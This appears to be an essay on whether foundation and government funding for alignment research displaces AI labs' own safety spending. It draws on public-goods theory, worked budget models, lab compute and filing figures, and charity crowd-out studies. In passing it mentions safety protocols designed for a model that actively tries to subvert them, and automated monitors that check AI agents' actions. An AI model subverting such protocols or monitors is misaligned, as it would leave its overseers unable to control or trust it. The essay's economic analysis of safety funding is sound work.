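# Does outside funding for alignment research displace AI labs' own spending?

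## What is crowding out, and who pays for alignment research today?

In public economics, crowding out is a drop in private spending that happens because a government or charity has started paying for the same thing. If private spending rises in response, economists call this crowding in. Both ideas were developed to study charity and company research, and they are now relevant to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend and how to notice when they don't.

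Labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), pay for alignment research by employing researchers and giving them computing power. Outside funding is money for alignment research that does not come from a lab's own budget. It comes from foundations, individual donors and governments, through grants, fellowships and public institutes.

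If a foundation gives $10 million to a university group, and a lab that can use the results cuts $10 million from its own alignment team, the world has about as much alignment research as before, and the foundation has in effect given the lab $10 million. Nobody appears to have measured whether this kind of displacement happens at AI labs. Researchers have measured it in other fields and economists have modeled it, but for AI even the basic spending figures are patchy.

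The theory of crowding out starts from public goods. One person's use of a public good leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can easily keep others from using it. A published method for detecting deception in an AI model fits this definition fairly well, since any lab can apply it, including labs that paid nothing. Private parties tend to underpay for public goods because each payer bears the whole cost of its contribution and gets only part of the benefit. Some alignment research doesn't fit the definition because part of its benefit is a private return, which only the lab receives. For example, a lab that gets its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably has a better product to sell.

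### The terms

In AI, crowding out happens when outside funding causes a lab to cut its own spending. For example, a lab might let its testing team shrink because a government institute has started running similar tests. Crowding in happens when outside funding causes a lab to spend more, as when a grant-funded group publishes a promising technique and a lab hires three people to develop it.

The "fall" is relative to what the lab would otherwise have spent. If a lab doubles its alignment budget but would have tripled it without the outside money, that is still crowding out.

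The crowd-out rate is the number of cents by which a lab's own spending falls for each dollar of outside funding. If *G* is outside funding and *L* is the lab's own spending, the rate is −Δ*L*/Δ*G*. Suppose outside funders add $10 million, and a lab that would have spent $100 million spends $94 million. The rate is 60 cents on the dollar, and total spending rises by only $4 million. If the lab spends $102 million instead, the rate is minus 20 cents, which is called crowding in, and total spending rises by $12 million.

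Additionality is the part of the funded work that nobody would have done without the funding. People often confuse it with crowding out, but you can't tell from a grant's additionality whether it reduces a lab's own spending. If a foundation pays for a doctoral student's alignment project that the student's university would have covered anyway, the grant has no additionality, yet no lab has changed its spending. A grant for a theory project that nobody would otherwise do is fully additional, but a lab might respond to the better-funded field by leaving one of its own posts empty.

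Whether outside research leads a lab to spend less or more on its own depends partly on whether it is a substitute or a complement. A substitute makes the lab's own research less worth paying for, and a complement makes it more worth paying for. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), a post by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), describes grants that plausibly include both. Coefficient Giving supported Percy Liang at Stanford in creating Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that evaluators now run on frontier models before release. A lab that can use Cybench for free has less reason to build its own version, so Cybench looks like a substitute. Coefficient Giving also supported Redwood Research, which designs safety protocols meant to hold even when a model actively tries to subvert them. Such a protocol does little until a lab's own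 engineers work on it, so it looks like a complement. Both labels are inferences from the kind of work involved, not from labs' accounts.

### What labs spend

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) proposes measures for the public to track, including how labs allocate compute, the processing power used to train and run models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work. For AI R&D that AI itself drives, the share was about 12%. Both figures cover one sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026.

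Numbers like these are safety shares, meaning the part of a lab's research budget or computing power that goes to safety work. They are easy to misread because they can be measured against different totals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research (work that makes models more powerful), safety research and customers. Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes compute used for customers. If half of a lab's compute went to R&D and half to customers, a 6% safety share of R&D would be 3% of the lab's total compute. In Gan's model, extra compute for safety can come from customers or capability research, and any compute a lab takes away from safety could go to either.

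News reports also differ on what counts as safety. Mint used the phrase "safety work", while Ghaffary's Bloomberg story about the same post, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, said that between 6% and 12% of computing resources, depending on the type of research, went toward "safety monitoring". About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and, as Mint reported, an automated monitor checks every action before they take it. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. If the 12% includes the compute for these systems, a good part of the safety share is a running cost of using agents. That cost would grow with the number of agents whether or not anyone learned anything new about alignment, and a foundation that pays for university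 research would be unlikely to displace it.

The line between safety and capabilities work is hard to draw. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) classify compute so that laws or voluntary commitments could limit how much of it companies use to make AI more powerful. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they design theirs to hold up when companies reframe their activities to avoid the capabilities label. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. A lab that followed their rule would therefore probably report a lower safety share than a lab that chose its own definition, even if both used their compute in the same way.

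The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first six months of 2026. Six percent of that is about $540 million, which is an upper limit on safety compute because a large part of the $8.95 billion must have gone to serving customers. If R&D took half, the figure drops to about $270 million. Both estimates assume that one week in July was typical of the months before it, and that an hour of compute costs the same whoever uses it. They also leave out research salaries, which could be substantial.

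An older and cruder method multiplies the number of safety researchers at each lab by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover compute, offices and other costs. An informal estimate made this way around 2023 came to $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Conjecture combined, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It was probably too low even then, since labs use far more compute than the nonprofits the doubling rule was based on. It was also based on 10 to 40 safety staff at Anthropic, which had 164 employees at the time. By September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, according to the newsletter thezvi's close reading of the company's stock market filing.

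### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research in its draft filing for an initial public offering (IPO), according to The Indian Express's summary of a Reuters review of the draft. The filing ought to be the best source for a dollar figure, since companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their finances. Anthropic submitted the draft confidentially to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. In it, the company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

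The remark about competition matters for crowding out because it implies that a lab has other uses for whatever it saves on safety, and so a real temptation to save. But companies write the risk section of a prospectus defensively, in case investors sue, and a careful lawyer would want a warning that safety uses up scarce resources whatever the actual budget. The remark is therefore decent evidence that the trade-off exists, but weak evidence of how Anthropic handles it.

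The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Companies often revise these documents between the draft and the public filing, so the press accounts of the missing figure describe only the draft. On the public version's cover, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. One listed risk is that, with AI now contributing to the company's own research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard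 new models".

The commentator thezvi, who worries a lot about AI risk, thinks Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company in its public filing, so it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. If he is right, the filing may understate what the company is prepared to spend. The Indian Express also reported from the filing that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay like that would not appear in a research budget, but it could easily cost more than a year of research grants, and no outside funder could have paid for it.

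### Foundations and individual donors

Coefficient Giving is the best-known foundation funder of work on AI risk. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving said that AI safety philanthropy was concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, and called this a weakness that other donors could correct.

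The post has no total for the field, but Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic funding to limit climate change in 2023 was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The climate funding was roughly $9 billion to $15 billion, which implies something like $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. This range isn't very reliable, because the ratio is rounded, compares two different years, and comes from a post written to persuade rich people that the field needs their money.

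It is also hard to reconcile with the grant records, which show about $46 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specializes in grants to individuals, added perhaps $4 million. Philanthropy for AI safety probably did not grow sixfold in a year, so the two counts must cover different things. Coefficient Giving's category includes security, policy and public education as well as technical research. Its examples of successful grants include a think tank's work on AI chips and online courses with more than 4,500 students. Alignment research is only part of the total, and the post does not give its share.

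Adding up the funders also double-counts some of the money, because about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's budget has come from Open Philanthropy. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from a new donor can lead Good Ventures to give roughly another dollar. Coefficient Giving has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches. The new donor's gift then brings in more money, but this isn't crowding in as defined above, because no lab's budget has changed.

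Other money comes through organizations that advise donors. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund run funds and advise donors independently of Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's partnerships team advises more than 20 individual donors. Some potential donors, including Anthropic staff who have pledged stock to charity, hold their wealth in lab shares, and it is unclear whether their gifts would count as outside funding.

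Labs also give grants. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million for technical safety research by academics, nonprofits and individuals. Any part of such a program that comes out of a lab's budget counts as lab spending, even though the researchers work elsewhere.

### Governments

According to an opinion column in Mint, the British government's AI Security Institute is the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge AI models. The column reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the equivalent US agency. Together, the two budgets come to around $100 million a year at a generous exchange rate. Much of that money pays for testing models that labs have already built, and some of it wouldn't count as alignment research under a strict definition. But testing may matter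 more for crowding out than anything else a government buys, because labs test their models too.

Grant programs are the other channel. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The UK institute leads the Alignment Project, a grant program to which companies also contribute. The table below compares the funding streams, but its divisions are somewhat artificial because both programs combine money from different kinds of funders.

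| Stream | Amount | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safety share of AI R&D compute | about 6% | 13–20 July 2026 | Company's own figure, via Mint |
| Anthropic: safety share of compute for AI-driven R&D | about 12% | 13–20 July 2026 | Company's own figure, via Mint |
| Anthropic: safety compute in dollars | up to about $540 million | First half of 2026 | **Estimate**: 6% of all compute and infrastructure expenses in The Indian Express |
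| DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture: safety teams | $32 million a year (range $19–54 million) | About 2023 | **Estimate** from headcount and salaries |
| All philanthropy for AI safety and security | about $450–750 million | 2024 | **Estimate**: derived from a ratio by Coefficient Giving |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | about $46 million | 2023 | Tally of grant records |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | 2023 | Tally of grant records |
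| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million a year | 2025 onward | Budget figure in Mint |
| US counterpart | about $10 million a year | 2026 | Budget figure in Mint |
| US National Science Foundation program | $20 million, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy | 2023–2024 | Announced amount |

The rows don't add up to a total. Some dollars appear twice, the years differ, and "safety" covers something different in almost every line.

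### Why the missing lab figures get in the way

Calculating a crowd-out rate requires the change in outside funding and the change it causes in lab spending. The table's data on outside funding are passable, but its only figure for lab spending is one company's share in one week, which can't show a change. Measuring crowding out would require data on the same lab's safety spending over several years, defined consistently.

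They would also need it to be precise, which is hard because labs spend so much. If we again assume that half of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, one percentage point of safety share would be worth around $90 million a year, about as much as the whole annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute. So if every pound the institute spent had led Anthropic to spend one pound less on safety, the safety share would have fallen from, say, 7% to 6%. A single week's sample can't rule that out, because an unusually large training run or a decision to count monitoring differently could move the share by as much.

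Growth also hides the effect. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. A lab growing that fast could let outside money replace much of what it would otherwise have spent on safety and still report higher safety spending every quarter. The lab and its critics could then each cite accurate figures to support their views. Other causes can also change the share of spending that goes to safety. Anthropic said in its September post that it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated on slowing the development of more powerful models. If that happened and the safety share rose, it would be very hard to tell how much outside funding had to do with it.

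Better data may be coming. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its compute with the type of work, the user and the model involved, then publish the totals by use. The logs are meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they would also give researchers the data series they now lack. Dean and Larsen estimate that with extra auditing the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to check whether a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example. But if the 6% is a share of total compute, the error is at least as large as all the compute Anthropic reported using for safety that week in July.

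## What does the theory of public goods predict when an outsider pays?

In the 1980s, economists modeled how private giving should change when somebody else starts paying for the same cause. In the simplest models, almost every outside dollar displaces a private one. To apply these models of charity to AI, you treat each lab as a donor and alignment research as the cause that all the donors benefit from. Nobody appears to have fitted such a model to a lab's behavior, so the worked examples use invented budgets. They still help show which facts about labs would make displacement large or small.

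### The neutrality result

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, models people who each split their income between private goods and one public good. Each person chooses how much to give, taking the others' gifts as fixed. Warr proved that moving income among these people does not change the total they give, even if the income goes from people who would give little of an extra dollar to people who would give more.

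The proof is short:

1. A person who gives something stops at the point where one more dollar for the public good is worth as much to them as one more dollar of private spending.
2. The worth of that extra dollar depends on how much of the public good there already is, whoever paid for it. So if you know the total, *G*, you can work out a giver's private spending without knowing their income. Call it *x*(*G*), a different function for each person.
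3. A giver's income minus their gift equals their private spending, so *w* − *g* = *x*(*G*).
4. Add this up over all the givers. Their combined income minus *G* equals the sum of all the *x*(*G*).

The only unknown in the last equation is *G*, and income enters it only as a combined amount. Moving income from one giver to another doesn't change the combined amount, so it doesn't change *G*. By step 2, it doesn't change anyone's private spending either. A giver who loses $100 therefore gives $100 less, and the giver who receives it gives $100 more.

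Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalized the result in *On the private provision of public goods*. They showed that, under weak assumptions, there is only one equilibrium, meaning one set of gifts that nobody wants to change given what the others give. A small redistribution among givers leaves the total unchanged, but a larger one changes who gives, and therefore the total. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of later work, point out that uniqueness matters because otherwise a redistribution might move the group from one equilibrium to another.

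Suppose a government taxes every giver $100 and spends the money on the same public good. Each giver sees the tax as $100 of their gift already made, so they cut their own giving by $100. The government's spending crowds out private giving dollar for dollar, and the total stays the same.

For the result to hold, givers must care only about the total and not about who paid for it, and a dollar must have the same effect whichever source it comes from. Everyone whose income changes must already be giving something, and Warr adds that nobody can lose more than they were giving, since they couldn't then cut their gift by the full loss. People must also be privately funding only one public good. With two or more, Warr's way of adding up the budgets no longer works, although later economists have found neutral redistributions in some of those cases. This makes the result harder to apply to alignment,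 because labs pay for many kinds of alignment research at once.

The theorem is more robust than this list suggests. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which unexpectedly moving income between members of a group didn't change the group's total contribution. But individual subjects adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts.

### When the payer was not already giving

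In Warr's theorem, the government takes its money from the givers. A foundation that funds alignment research takes nothing from labs, so the labs end up better off and the theorem doesn't apply without modification.

Suppose a lab has a budget of *W* and an outsider has already paid for an amount *F* of safety research. The lab has the same choices as if its budget were *W* + *F* and it had to spend at least *F* on safety research. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, call the sum of a donor's own money and everyone else's contributions the donor's "social income". The lab divides the added income much as it would any windfall. If it would put 6 cents of an extra dollar into safety, each outside dollar raises total safety research by 6 cents, and the lab moves 94 cents of its own money from safety to other things. Economists call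 this an income effect, a change in what people buy because they can afford more.

Lancaster (1996), in *Mixing Government with Voluntaryism*, gave a general proof that money from outside a group of givers reduces their gifts, but never by enough to cancel it out. He also showed that the net gain shrinks toward zero as the number of givers grows, because each giver cuts back in response to what the others still give.

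Public money is a similar case when it comes from taxpayers who weren't already giving, as must be true of nearly everyone whose taxes fund the UK AI Security Institute. Lancaster found that taxing non-givers raises the total by less than the tax. In *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2014) get the same result when givers know their own income but not each other's. They also find that taxing people who always give still changes nothing.

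Lancaster's outsider doesn't react to what the givers do. Real grantmakers probably do to some extent, since a foundation that wants more alignment research has good reason to look for areas that labs neglect. A foundation that gives less whenever labs give more is one more giver in Warr's group, and moving money between it and a lab wouldn't change total funding.

### A worked example

Take a lab with a budget of 1,000, in whatever unit you like. It spends *g* on safety and the rest on everything else, and outside funders spend *F* on safety. As an illustration, suppose the lab chooses *g* to make this as large as possible:

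(1,000 − *g*)^0.94 × (*g* + *F*)^0.06

Given the exponents in this formula, the lab wants 6% of the combined pot, 1,000 + *F*, to go to safety. Without outside funding, it spends 60 on safety. If outsiders put in 20, the pot is 1,020 and the lab wants 61.2 to go to safety. Outsiders have already paid 20 of that, so the lab pays the other 41.2. Its own spending falls by 18.8, a crowd-out rate of 94%.

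The lab keeps cutting its spending as *F* grows, until it spends nothing at about *F* = 64. From then on, each outside dollar adds a full dollar of safety research, because the lab has nothing left to cut. The funder therefore adds almost nothing unless it spends enough to replace the lab's spending entirely, and it gets full value only for what it spends beyond that point. At *F* = 100 there is 100 of safety research instead of 60, so the funder has paid 100 for an extra 40.

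With several labs, each one can rely on the others as well as on the outsider. For *n* identical labs with an exponent of *a* on safety (0.06 here), the crowd-out rate is

*n*(1 − *a*) / (*n*(1 − *a*) + *a*)

The displacement rate comes from adding up each lab's best choice, (1 − *a*)*G* = *a*(1,000 − *g*), over all the labs. For five labs, the rate is 98.7%. Without outside money, each of the five spends about 12.6, for a total of 63, barely more than the 60 that one lab would spend alone. An outside grant of 20 raises the total to about 63.3.

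If the five labs could sign a binding agreement, each would want to spend 60, for a total of 300. Without one, the labs in this model spend only a little over a fifth of that, and outside money hardly reduces the shortfall until it has replaced their own spending.

We can check Warr's theorem with the same formula. Two labs with budgets of 1,000 each spend about 30.9 on safety, or 61.9 together. If we move 20 of budget from one lab to the other, they spend 10.9 and 50.9, and the total stays the same. If we move 40 instead, the poorer lab stops spending on safety and the richer one spends 62.4, so the total rises slightly. This second transfer is an example of the larger redistributions in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's result.

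The 94% rate depends on the formula's assumption that a lab putting 6% of its budget into safety also puts 6% of an extra dollar into safety, so it isn't an estimate for any real lab. The crowd-out rate for a single lab is one minus the share of the extra dollar that goes to safety. A lab might easily spend 6% of its budget on safety but 30 cents of its next dollar, perhaps because its most urgent commercial needs are already covered. Its rate would then be 70%. The first section's figures on Anthropic's compute measure the average share, so they are weak evidence about the next dollar.

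### Research that no lab pays for

If no lab funds a certain kind of research and none was about to start, there is no lab spending for outside money to displace directly, so the crowd-out rate is zero. This may be true of some theoretical alignment work whose results are far from any product and which a university group can do without access to a frontier model. According to Lancaster, someone may contribute nothing to a public good because they have too little money compared with the other givers or because they want the good less.

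This is why funders look for neglected areas, and in general they are right to. But zero spending by labs doesn't prove that nothing has been displaced. In the example, a lab facing *F* = 100 spends nothing on safety because outsiders are paying. The next outside dollar would displace nothing, but the first 64 displaced spending by the lab. A lab with no team working on a problem today might also have planned to hire one next year, until a foundation paid for the work.

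The model also predicts that a slightly smaller lab may do no safety research and rely entirely on its bigger rival. Suppose the lab with a budget of 1,000 spends its 60 on safety. A second lab with the same preferences will add to this only if its own budget is above 940, so a lab that is 7% smaller spends nothing. Similarly, Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that the model predicts the fraction of people who contribute will fall toward zero as an economy grows. Since many people do give to charity, he concluded that the model had little, if any, predictive power and needed to include motives other than concern for the total contributed.

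The same objection applies to labs. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the much smaller startup Conjecture all had safety staff in 2023, which wouldn't happen if each cared only about the total amount of safety work and the smaller ones could rely on the largest. Different preferences could explain some of this, since a small company whose founders worry a lot about AI might contribute anyway. A more natural explanation is that labs get something from doing the work themselves.

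### Private returns

Bernheim had drawn the same conclusion about charity in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986), arguing that the assumption that people care about their own gifts only for what they add to the total has "untenable implications." Andreoni built the best-known alternative in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990). In his models, people also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving. A government grant doesn't give them that glow, so it can't fully replace a person's own gift, and crowding out is incomplete.

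The warm-glow model of giving can apply to companies even though they don't have feelings, because it requires only that a giver's own contribution brings it a benefit that other people's contributions don't. For a lab, that benefit is the private return on its own alignment spending, which can include an easier time hiring researchers who want to work somewhere that takes safety seriously.

To see how much this matters, split the exponent of 0.06 in the worked example into two halves, one for total safety research and one for the lab's own:

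(1,000 − *g*)^0.94 × (*g* + *F*)^0.03 × *g*^0.03

Without outside money, the lab still spends 60. With *F* = 20 it now spends about 52.1, so the crowd-out rate is 39% rather than 94%. However much outsiders pay, the lab's spending never falls below about 30.9. If the whole 0.06 applied to the lab's own spending, outside money would not change it.

The difference is larger with five labs. Together they spend about 184 without outside funding, and an outside grant of 20 reduces that by about 3, a crowd-out rate of 15%. Adding labs therefore raises the rate toward 100% when there is no private return and lowers it when there is one.

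Ribar and Wilhelm describe two opposing effects of having more donors. Each donor cuts its own giving to offset part of the increase that remains after the others' cuts, which pushes crowding out toward complete. But as others provide more of the public good, concern for the total becomes a weaker reason for each donor to give, and the private motive that remains doesn't depend on how much others give. Ribar and Wilhelm show that with a very large number of donors, crowding out is almost always either zero or complete. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so partial crowding out is still quite possible for them.

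The result of zero crowding out depends on the private benefit from a donor's first dollar not shrinking to zero as the supply of the public good grows. This condition could fail for labs. If outsiders produced safety tools so good and simple to install that a lab needed no safety team to use them, the lab might get very little from doing its own research.

For a private return to slow a lab's cuts, it also has to diminish. Lancaster showed that when every dollar of a person's own giving brings the same amount of joy, a tax still displaces gifts dollar for dollar. Outside money is a bit different because of the income effect, but the logic is similar. A constant private return makes the lab spend more to begin with, but doesn't slow its cuts when outside money arrives. A diminishing return does, because each dollar the lab cuts makes the next one more valuable to keep. Diminishing returns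 seem like the safer assumption for labs, since the first few engineers who make a chatbot follow instructions are probably worth more to a company than the hundredth.

### When outside research isn't the same thing

So far, a dollar of outside research has done exactly the same job as a dollar of a lab's own. Gayle (2024), in *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, allows for both substitutes and complements in charity, so some donors give less when a government grant arrives and others give more. The worked example can include this if you replace *g* + *F* with

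(*g*^*r* + *F*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

The number *r* measures how well one kind of research can replace the other. At *r* = 1 the two kinds are perfect substitutes, and the formula is the same as before. As *r* falls they become worse substitutes, and below zero each kind is of little use without the other. The table gives the lab's own spending for a few values of *r*, again with a budget of 1,000.

| Value of *r* | Lab's spending when *F* = 20 | When *F* = 60 | When *F* = 120 |
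|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 17.2 |
| 0 (the limit as *r* approaches zero) | 30.9 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| −1 | 26.6 | 37.7 | 44.5 |

The relevant comparisons are along the table's rows, since changing *r* also changes how much useful research a given amount of money buys. When *r* is above zero, the lab spends less as outside funding grows, which is crowding out. At zero, outside funding has no effect on the lab's spending. Below zero, the lab spends more as outside funding grows, which is crowding in. For example, when *r* is −1 and *F* rises from 60 to 120, the lab's spending rises from about 37.7 to 44.5, or about 11 cents for each additional outside dollar.

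The sign changes at *r* = 0 because of the term *g*^*r* / (*g*^*r* + *F*^*r*), which measures how much of the combined result depends on the lab's own money. The larger this term, the more the lab gains by spending slightly more. More outside money makes the term smaller when *r* is positive and larger when *r* is negative.

The row for −1 is only a rough guide. It implies that a lab would spend nothing if outsiders did no research, because its own work would be useless alone. In fact, labs do plenty of safety research that needs nothing from outsiders. The lab's spending in that row also never rises above 60, however much outsiders spend. A more realistic formula would give the lab some benefit from working alone, which would probably make crowding in weaker.

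The effect also depends on how much safety the lab wants. In the example, a lab that can get more safety for its money is willing to buy more of it. Suppose instead that a lab wants only enough safety to release its next model. Let that level be 20 and keep *r* at −1. The lab has to spend 30 to reach it when *F* = 60, but only 24 when *F* = 120. The outside research makes the lab's own research more productive, so the lab does less of it. Even research that looks like a complement, such as Redwood Research's protocols, could therefore reduce spending at a lab with a fixed safety target.

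### Which assumptions fit labs worst

The theory allows crowd-out rates from nearly 100% to below zero. A lab's rate depends mostly on how well outside research can replace its own and on how much of the benefit of its own research it keeps for itself. The highest predicted rates come from assuming that outside research is a perfect replacement and that the lab keeps none of that benefit.

For competing companies, the assumption that givers care only about the total is the hardest to believe, because a lab also cares how its product compares with its rivals'. A published method that makes every lab's models more reliable gives none of them an advantage, so it can't replace research a lab does to get ahead. But it's hard to know how large the private returns from such research are, and Anthropic's warning to investors on this point is slight evidence against the idea that safety research obviously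 pays for itself.

Perfect substitution is nearly as implausible for much of what labs do. An outside group usually can't work on a model that the lab hasn't released, and it can't run a lab's internal monitoring. But the simple model could be close to the truth for standard tests, which a government institute can run as well as a lab can.

Some of the other assumptions are also wrong, but correcting them doesn't help funders. In the worked example the lab has a fixed budget, and crowding out is 94% instead of 100% only because of the income effect. A company that can raise as much money as it likes at a steady cost has no fixed budget, so it spends on safety until the last dollar just earns back its cost. If the company benefits only from the total amount of safety research, regardless of who funds it, outside funding uses up the best opportunities and the company cuts its own spending by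 exactly the same amount. Real labs are probably somewhere in between, since their resources are limited but not fixed, though the difference between 94% and 100% hardly matters to a funder.

The neutrality result also depends on givers ignoring how their decisions affect prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, which models countries as the givers, proves that neutrality fails if they take those effects into account, even when they are all identical. This might matter for a few large labs that buy a big share of the world's AI chips and hire from the same small group of researchers. If neutrality fails, the total changes, but it might rise or fall.

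The predicted displacement also depends on what labs know. Lancaster shows that people who can see the actual total given to a cause will cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax that funds it, even if they never notice where the tax goes. Barbieri and Malueg allow givers to be uncertain about each other's incomes, and in one of their examples a proportional income tax displaces more than a dollar of giving per dollar raised. That example involves a tax on the givers, however, so it doesn't carry over directly to a foundation's grant.

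Labs publish so little about their safety spending that no lab can see the total and respond to it. A lab's managers also couldn't work out from the sum of everyone's grants how much useful research their lab no longer needs to do itself. They would have to judge from the results, such as a paper they can apply or a test they can run for free. This probably makes displacement slower than in the models, and perhaps smaller. If a foundation pays for three years of theoretical work, a lab has little reason to change its plans until that work produces something.

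## Did outside money displace private money in other fields?

Economists have looked for displacement mainly in charity, where government grants go to organizations that also rely on private gifts, and in company research, where governments fund companies directly or fund university science that companies can use. Their estimates range from more than a dollar of private money displaced per dollar granted to a clear increase in private spending. Much of that range comes from differences in method and in what each researcher counted. Every statement below about labs is an inference from these fields.

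### Why simple comparisons mislead

*Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* (Payne 2009) explains why checking whether private giving falls when public money rises is a poor way to measure displacement. Other factors can raise both at once, which hides any displacement. For example, voters who care about poverty give to charities that help the poor and also elect politicians who fund those charities, and a flood brings in both private gifts and public money. Most early studies of charities found no displacement.

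The same problem would arise in studying AI labs. If an AI model did something alarming, foundations and labs would probably both spend more on alignment research, which would look like crowding in.

The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects private funding only by changing public funding. Instruments commonly come from politics. For example, a state may get more or less federal money depending on how senior its members of Congress are, which few donors consider when deciding how much to give to charity. Researchers use the instrument to predict each charity's grants, then look at how private gifts respond to the predicted part alone. Other researchers use a sudden event, such as the drop in US arts funding after Republicans took control of Congress in the 1990s.

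Payne also reviews studies of federal block grants to American states. States may be a better comparison for labs than households giving to charity are, because states and labs both divide a budget among many programs. If a state treats the grant like any other income, total spending on the program should rise by only 5 to 10 cents per grant dollar, about what the previous section's budget model predicts for a lab. Early studies found much larger increases, which economists called the flypaper effect because the money seemed to stick where it landed. Payne attributes the effect mostly to the statistical problem above. Where it persists, she points to rules that limit what states can do with the money. That isn't encouraging for funders, since a foundation has no such rules to bind a lab.

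### Grants to charities

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied the 1985 to 2002 tax returns of 8,062 American charities that provided social services such as food, housing, legal help or job training. The average charity took in $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising. Their instruments were measures of the seniority of each state's members of Congress.

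They estimated three effects:

- An extra dollar in grants reduced private donations by about 76 cents.
- An extra dollar in grants reduced the charity's fundraising budget by about 14 cents.
- A dollar less spent on fundraising reduced donations by about $5.64.

Multiplying the last two gives a loss of about 80 cents, slightly more than the whole fall in donations. The difference, a rise of about 4 cents, is the donors' own response to the grant. So the crowd-out rate was about 75%, but donors gave less because the charities asked less often, not because the government had stepped in. Andreoni and Payne suggest that managers see fundraising as a necessary evil and worry about watchdog groups that give low ratings to charities with high fundraising costs. Many donors couldn't have known about the grant, because the tax filings became public only later.

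A charity that cuts its fundraising also saves what that fundraising would have cost. Once you count that saving, each dollar of grants added about 38 cents to what the charity could spend on services.

The 76-cent estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 30 cents, so the data are compatible with a displacement rate of roughly 18% to 134%. Leaving out charities concerned with crime and legal aid lowered the estimate to 55%, and adding environmental charities raised it to 126%. The instruments were also fairly weak, and charities in states with more senior Democratic representatives got smaller grants, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that senior representatives bring more money to their states. The fundraising result was more consistent, with fundraising explaining at least 72% of the displacement in every version of the analysis.

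Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, repeated the analysis with up to 15 years of data on more than 13,000 Canadian charities. Canadian tax forms are more detailed than American ones and show whether money came from individuals, fundraising events or other charities, mostly foundations. Total displacement was between 83% and 98%, again mostly because charities reduced their fundraising. But this time individuals and other charities responded differently. Individuals gave slightly more when a charity won a grant and its fundraising stayed the same, while grants directly displaced 30% of the revenue from other charities.

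Andreoni and Payne attribute this to differences in what donors know. Individuals know little about a charity and take a grant as a sign that it is good. Foundations have already studied the charity, so they learn little from the grant and conclude that their own money is less needed. On this account, a lab is much more like a foundation than an individual donor, since it employs people who can judge alignment research for themselves.

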